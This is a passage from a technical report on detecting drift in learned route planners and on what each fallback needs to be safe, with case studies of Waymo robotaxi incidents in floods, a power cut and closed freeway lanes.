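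| Levenshtein ratio (a similarity score) | 8 | 12 |
| Levenshtein distance | 7 | 8 |
| Jaro similarity (matching symbols and their order) | 5 | 9 |

None of these five measures gave a false alarm in 24 comparisons without a change. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would do the same about 29% of the time, so the result does not show that the rate is below 5%. The lack of false alarms makes an alarm more believable. Lee and Shim conclude that it also makes a "no drift" result trustworthy, but that depends on how many changes the detector misses. Jaro similarity had no false alarms but missed three of the eight changes in the maze.

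The size of the distance does not reliably indicate harm. Under the fixed choice of actions, the average Levenshtein distance from the best path was 2.65 without noise and 2.19 at a noise level of 0.2. The changed maze brought the routes closer to the best path, and the test correctly flagged this as a change.

The CartPole results are harder to apply to a planner in service, because Lee and Shim trained a new network for each setting. The policy changed along with the physics, and either could have altered the sequences. A planner in service normally keeps the same policy when the weather changes.

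The method also compares batches, so the study does not report how many trips pass before an alarm. Collecting 1,000 trips would take the 20-truck fleet 25 days. Lee and Shim did not test changes in the reward and left larger problems and changes confined to part of the environment for future work.

For road planners, the distance can also miss a delay, because snow can slow a truck without changing its route. If the road from Upton to Marsh takes 5 hours instead of 2, the string is still D–U–M–P and the distance is zero. Recording the last place passed at every hour would add three more U's to the string and raise the distance to 3. To catch such delays, the operator would have to choose states that include time or use the delay detector as well.

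### What each fallback needs to be safe

After an alarm, the operator can replan with a conventional solver, slow or stop the vehicle, hand over to a person, or retrain the planner.

Replanning needs correct current costs and a list of the roads, speeds or ports that are still available. If a broken sensor caused the problem, a conventional solver that reads the same sensor will make the same mistake. The operator also has to test the fallback under difficult conditions, because a simple method can also perform badly. In the Ingolstadt simulations with accidents, trips took more than twice as long under the simple max-pressure rule as under the learned IDQN controller.

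The operator also needs a rule for switching back. If the same score both starts and ends the fallback, a small change in delays can make control switch back and forth. Requiring, say, 20 ordinary trips before the learned planner returns would prevent this.

Slowing down is safe only if the hazard is less dangerous at low speed. This is often true on ice but not in deep water. Stopping requires somewhere the vehicle can wait without blocking others, and an electric truck also needs enough charge to leave again. A ship in a gale may have to keep moving to steer, so its safe fallback might be a slower course away from the storm.

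A person who takes over needs time to understand the situation, a good view of it, and the authority and controls to act. The operator also needs enough staff for a day when many vehicles ask for help at once, and a staffing plan based on an average day would not show how many that is. Suppose ten remote staff each take a minute per request, so together they can answer 600 an hour. If a power cut raises requests from 300 an hour to 900, the queue grows by 300 an hour. After two hours, a vehicle that asks for help has to wait an hour.

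Retraining takes longer than the other responses, so the operator needs one of them in the meantime. It also requires enough data from the new conditions, and the fallback can make that data hard to get. If every truck avoids the snowy pass, the operator collects no data on driving over it. The operator must also test the new policy in ordinary conditions before releasing it. In *Sim2Signal*, randomised training helped one controller in snow but made it worse in rain.

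For any of these responses, the operator should measure recovery from the time of the change, not from the alarm, because a delay in raising the alarm adds to the loss.

### Driverless cars in floods

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has used several of these fallbacks on public roads. Its incidents involve three kinds of failure. In a perception failure, the car does not recognise a hazard. In a planning failure, it recognises the hazard but chooses the wrong action. In a fleet operation failure, the company sends cars into conditions they cannot handle or is unable to support them quickly enough.

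On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo told the US road safety regulator that the car detected potentially untraversable water and continued at reduced speed (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away but injured no one. Another empty Waymo had needed rescue from high water in the city on 4 April, according to Traffic Technology Today.

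The car detected the water on 20 April. It may have misjudged the depth, which would be a perception failure, or judged it correctly and driven on anyway, which would be a planning failure. Waymo left the form's section on the cause blank, so the filing gives no basis for blaming a learned planner.

Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems. On the day of the incident, it had already restricted when and where its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes. The permanent remedy was still under development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall. The interim remedy relied on avoiding dangerous roads in advance, so it depended on timely weather information.

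Waymo told Atlanta's main newspaper, AJC (2026), that a sudden storm in May had flooded roads there before the official flash flood advisory. It said that such alerts were only one of the signals it monitored. One car needed recovery, and a "handful" of others got stuck temporarily.

Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was riding in a Waymo that got stuck three times. She said it drove into one flooded road at normal speed, and remote staff had to reverse it out of water two other times. The 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. Her account suggests that the car did not detect the water, but it is one passenger's observation rather than a technical finding. It also shows that handing control to a person can free a car without preventing it from getting stuck again.

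Waymo responded differently to two storms in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that on 18 November several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, and Waymo paused its service. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, the company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. The remaining cars still blocked roads.

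Five days later, Waymo paused the service before the next storm arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). This fallback does not rely on each car detecting a flood, but it left passengers without service at the start of Thanksgiving week.

### Failed traffic signals and closed lanes

The clearest failure of fleet operation came during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but sometimes request human confirmation that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. Many simultaneous requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

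By Waymo's account, the cars could handle a dark signal, but the procedure for confirming their decisions, which had worked during smaller outages, was overwhelmed when the cars met thousands of dark signals in a day. Waymo eventually paused the service and told cars to pull over and park before returning to their depots in groups. It also began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This shortens the queue for human help but removes some human checks, so it is safe only if the cars' own decisions are reliable.

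According to a comment from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have needed to move particular cars first. Remote assistance that treats every car separately may not find the right order, even if it answers each request quickly.

After gridlock involving Waymo cars amid holiday crowds on 4 July 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

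NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) comes closer to identifying a planning failure. It describes cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive at speed because they wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The first cause is a planning failure and the second is a perception failure. The description does not specify whether a learned model set the priorities.

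In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for two further problems. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Police had directed traffic at junctions during the San Francisco power cut, so a car that correctly treats a dark signal as a four-way stop also has to recognise when an officer's signals override that rule.
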